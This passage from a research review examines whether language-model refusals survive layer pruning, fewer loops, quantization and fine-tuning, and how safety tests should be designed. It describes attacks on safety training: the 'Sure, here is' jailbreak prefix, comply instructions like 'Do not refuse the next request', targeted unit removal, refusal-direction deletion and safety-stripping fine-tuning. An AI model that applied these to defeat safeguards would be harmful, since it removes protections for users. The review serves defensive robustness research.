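which is close to the measured figure. The two weaknesses therefore seem to add up without making each other worse. Even so, a developer who tests jailbreaks only at full depth will underestimate how often they work on the shortened model.

Azizi and colleagues tested their retrained models against only two of the three templates, leaving out the one with the instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here is". Qi and colleagues found that refusal in full-size models depends heavily on the first few words of the reply, and this template exploits that weakness. The omission is important because random-depth training does nothing specific to correct the weakness.

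In Mask2Shield's training, Ying and colleagues added one of 17 mild instructions to comply, such as "Do not refuse the next request," to a quarter of the harmful examples. This may help against simple jailbreaks, but their tests used no such instructions.

The two masking methods, Mask2Shield and Addition by Subtraction, have the best evidence of resisting targeted removal, because researchers made a new selection of units to remove on the retrained models. However, Ying and colleagues kept the selection thresholds and every other attack setting the same as for the original models. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker would change the settings until the attack worked better. Under a second removal procedure, the retrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 12% of HarmBench requests after the last round, while the original models averaged about 96%.

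Fine-tuning is the largest omission. Azizi and colleagues assume an operator who changes only the number of loops, and both masking studies exclude attackers who retrain the model. Safety training in open-weight models is generally easy to weaken by fine-tuning, and Azizi and colleagues cite several studies in which light fine-tuning disturbed the weights behind refusal. None of the seven methods should count as protection against someone willing to fine-tune.

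### Training for one cut and making another

Protection against one change to a model sometimes carries over to a similar change. In most of the models in Addition by Subtraction, protection against switching off units also worked against removing the refusal direction. But protection may not carry over even between two depths of the same model. Safety training on the last loop prevented most harmful help at shallow depths in Ouro but not in Huginn.

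Protection seems less likely to carry over between different kinds of cut. Ordinary models that lose layers tend to lose maths before refusal, while Ouro-1.4B-Thinking lost refusal before grade-school maths when it ran fewer loops. Training that repairs one kind of damage may therefore not repair the other. A model trained to refuse after two loops has learned to work with an early version of the running vector. Deleting layer 12 from its repeated block changes every loop, including the first.

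### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, usually to save memory. It does not shorten the model, since every layer stays in place, but people who shorten models for phones often quantize them as well.

Huang and colleagues give the basic formula. A number X becomes the integer

q = clip( round(X / S) + Z ),

where S is the step size, Z is an offset, and clip keeps the result within the available range. Four bits allow 16 different values. With a step of 0.1 and no offset, a weight of 0.34 becomes the integer 3, which the model reads back as 0.3. Each error is small, but there are billions of them, and later layers work on the results of earlier ones.

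In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) applied four quantization methods to two models and asked each version 1,067 questions that call for a refusal or a careful answer. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge labelled safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
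| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama was also safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QUIP# at 4, so fewer bits did not always mean less safety. A developer therefore has to test each model after quantizing it, and can't choose a safe method by name or precision alone. None of the study's four benchmarks measured over-refusal, so some of the safer versions may simply refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

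The result also depends on the language of the test. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports results for Gemma-7B before and after quantization with GPTQ, another common method. The share of safe answers to harmful requests rose slightly in English, from 92.9% to 93.4%, but fell in Korean from 50.9% to 43.9%, a drop that an English-only test would have missed.

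Le reports in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* that 4-bit QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantized model, can substantially weaken the model's safety training. Gromov and colleagues used QLoRA to heal pruned models because it needs little memory. A model healed this way could lose refusals through the pruning, the lower precision and the fine-tuning, and a single test at the end would not show which step was responsible.

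Some repairs were designed for quantized models, not for models with missing layers. Le's method moves the quantized weights back toward directions associated with safe behaviour, and *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* proposes a safety patch that takes the quantization into account.

The best example of combining pruning with quantization is a filter, the small Llama Guard that Fedorov and colleagues pruned and stored at 4 bits. The main tests of the seven retraining methods did not include pruned models that were also quantized, so they do not show how a retrained model would behave in the form usually used on a phone.

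### Model size

Running two loops instead of four raised harmful compliance from 3.8% to 20.5% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (from about 10 to 53 harmful answers), but only from 3.5% to 5.4% in the 2.6-billion-parameter version (from about 9 to 14). These results might suggest that larger models are safer when shortened.

Two model sizes cannot establish a trend, because the models may differ in something else that matters. These two also differ in depth, with 48 layers per loop in the larger model and 24 in the smaller one. At "half depth", each token therefore passes through 96 layers in the larger model and 48 in the smaller one. The comparison gives a different result when it is based on this number of layers.

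| Layers of computation | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 20.5% (two loops) | 34.4% (one loop) |
| 96 | 3.8% (four loops) | 5.4% (two loops) |

At equal depth, the larger model gave harmful help more often, though the difference at 96 layers is only about four answers. This comparison is not decisive either, because it compares the smaller model's final loop with an earlier loop of the larger one. But it shows that the apparent advantage of size could come from depth.

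Other results for Ouro also do not fit a simple trend. In the base version of the 2.6B model, harmful compliance rose from 11.7% at three loops to 36.1% at one. Wang and colleagues found that the larger model was less safe than the smaller one after ordinary preference training.

Mask2Shield tests four sizes of Qwen2.5 trained with the same recipe. The original models were about equally vulnerable to unit removal, but the training worked less well on the larger ones. After training, harmful answers to the 313 requests rose with model size, from 2 at 1.5 billion parameters to 44 at 14 billion. Perhaps 600 pairs of training examples are too few for a larger model, or the fixed attack settings suit some sizes better than others. The Llama models show no such pattern, and Phi-4, about as large as the biggest Qwen model, gave only one harmful answer, so model family seems to matter at least as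 much as size.

None of the seven methods has results for a model with more than about 15 billion parameters. The largest models, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4, ran with all their layers. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, was the largest language model that researchers retrained and then tested at reduced depth. SafeDepth used an 8-billion-parameter model but kept its weights frozen, and L-PPO shortened only the image encoder attached to a 7-billion-parameter model.

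Computing demands are one likely reason for the limit. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that Mask2Shield's full fine-tuning and frozen teacher need more computing resources as models grow. Random-depth training would be easier to try on a larger model because it trains only LoRA matrices.

### What a sound test would report

A developer who lets operators choose the depth should report refusal and over-refusal at every depth offered. Azizi and colleagues recommend this for looped models, instead of a single figure measured at full depth. The developer should also identify the worst depth and, if there are too many possible cuts to test them all, test a random sample that includes cuts not used in training. If the released model will be quantized, the developer should test the quantized version.

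Testing whether a model still refuses harmful requests requires having it write its own answers, because a model can pick the safe option on a multiple-choice test and still not refuse. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction deleted. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the original. But the judge labelled 63.3% of its written answers safe, compared with 93.1% for the original.

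Safety rates should count only coherent answers, but the developer should also report how many answers were coherent. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking ran one loop, only 98 of its 260 answers to harmful prompts were coherent. About 61 of those gave harmful help. That is 62.2% of the coherent answers, but a user who sent all 260 prompts would get harmful help on 23% of them.

Small tests can miss important changes. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate of about 3%. A researcher would need roughly 1,800 prompts at each depth to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.5% to 5.4%, or fewer if both depths get the same prompts. Most of the over-refusal tests in the first table used 200 prompts or fewer.

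Testing only one answer per prompt can also mislead. Many tests always take the model's most probable next token, while chat applications often choose at random among several likely tokens. A model that refuses in such a test may still comply on one attempt in ten when its tokens are chosen at random. Azizi and colleagues repeated their measurements on the released models with random sampling, and fewer loops still made the models less safe. Tests of retrained models should also include random sampling.

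People should check the judge separately at each depth, because shortened models make different mistakes from full ones. Dhoka and colleagues had one author label 240 answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the phrase search had classified them. The search found 88% of the true refusals, and 94% of the answers it marked as refusals were refusals. It would measure a true refusal rate of 50% as about 47%. This error is small, but the sample combined unpruned, pruned and healed models. Agreement could be much worse on pruned models alone, as it was for the image-encoder exits that produced the most broken text.

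Kharinaev and colleagues offer a better method for human checks. Five people trained in linguistics rated each answer as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error. The error label was only for gibberish and repetition, so broken answers didn't count as refusals or as harmful help. For the 2-bit QUIP# version of Llama, the raters found that unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and errors from 0.7% to 6.3%. The automated judge agreed with the raters 92% of the time, but a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed about 80% of the time, because the raters labeled about 80% of the answers safe.

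The test also needs an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. For masked training, the attacker should choose again which units to remove and how many, while checking that the model can still write. For early exits and loops, the attacker should look for the weakest depth and search for jailbreaks that work there. For SafeDepth, the attacker should write prompts that push the router toward unsafe paths. A developer who wants to protect only against accidental damage can leave out fine-tuning attacks, but should say so, because users may otherwise assume that the refusals are permanent.
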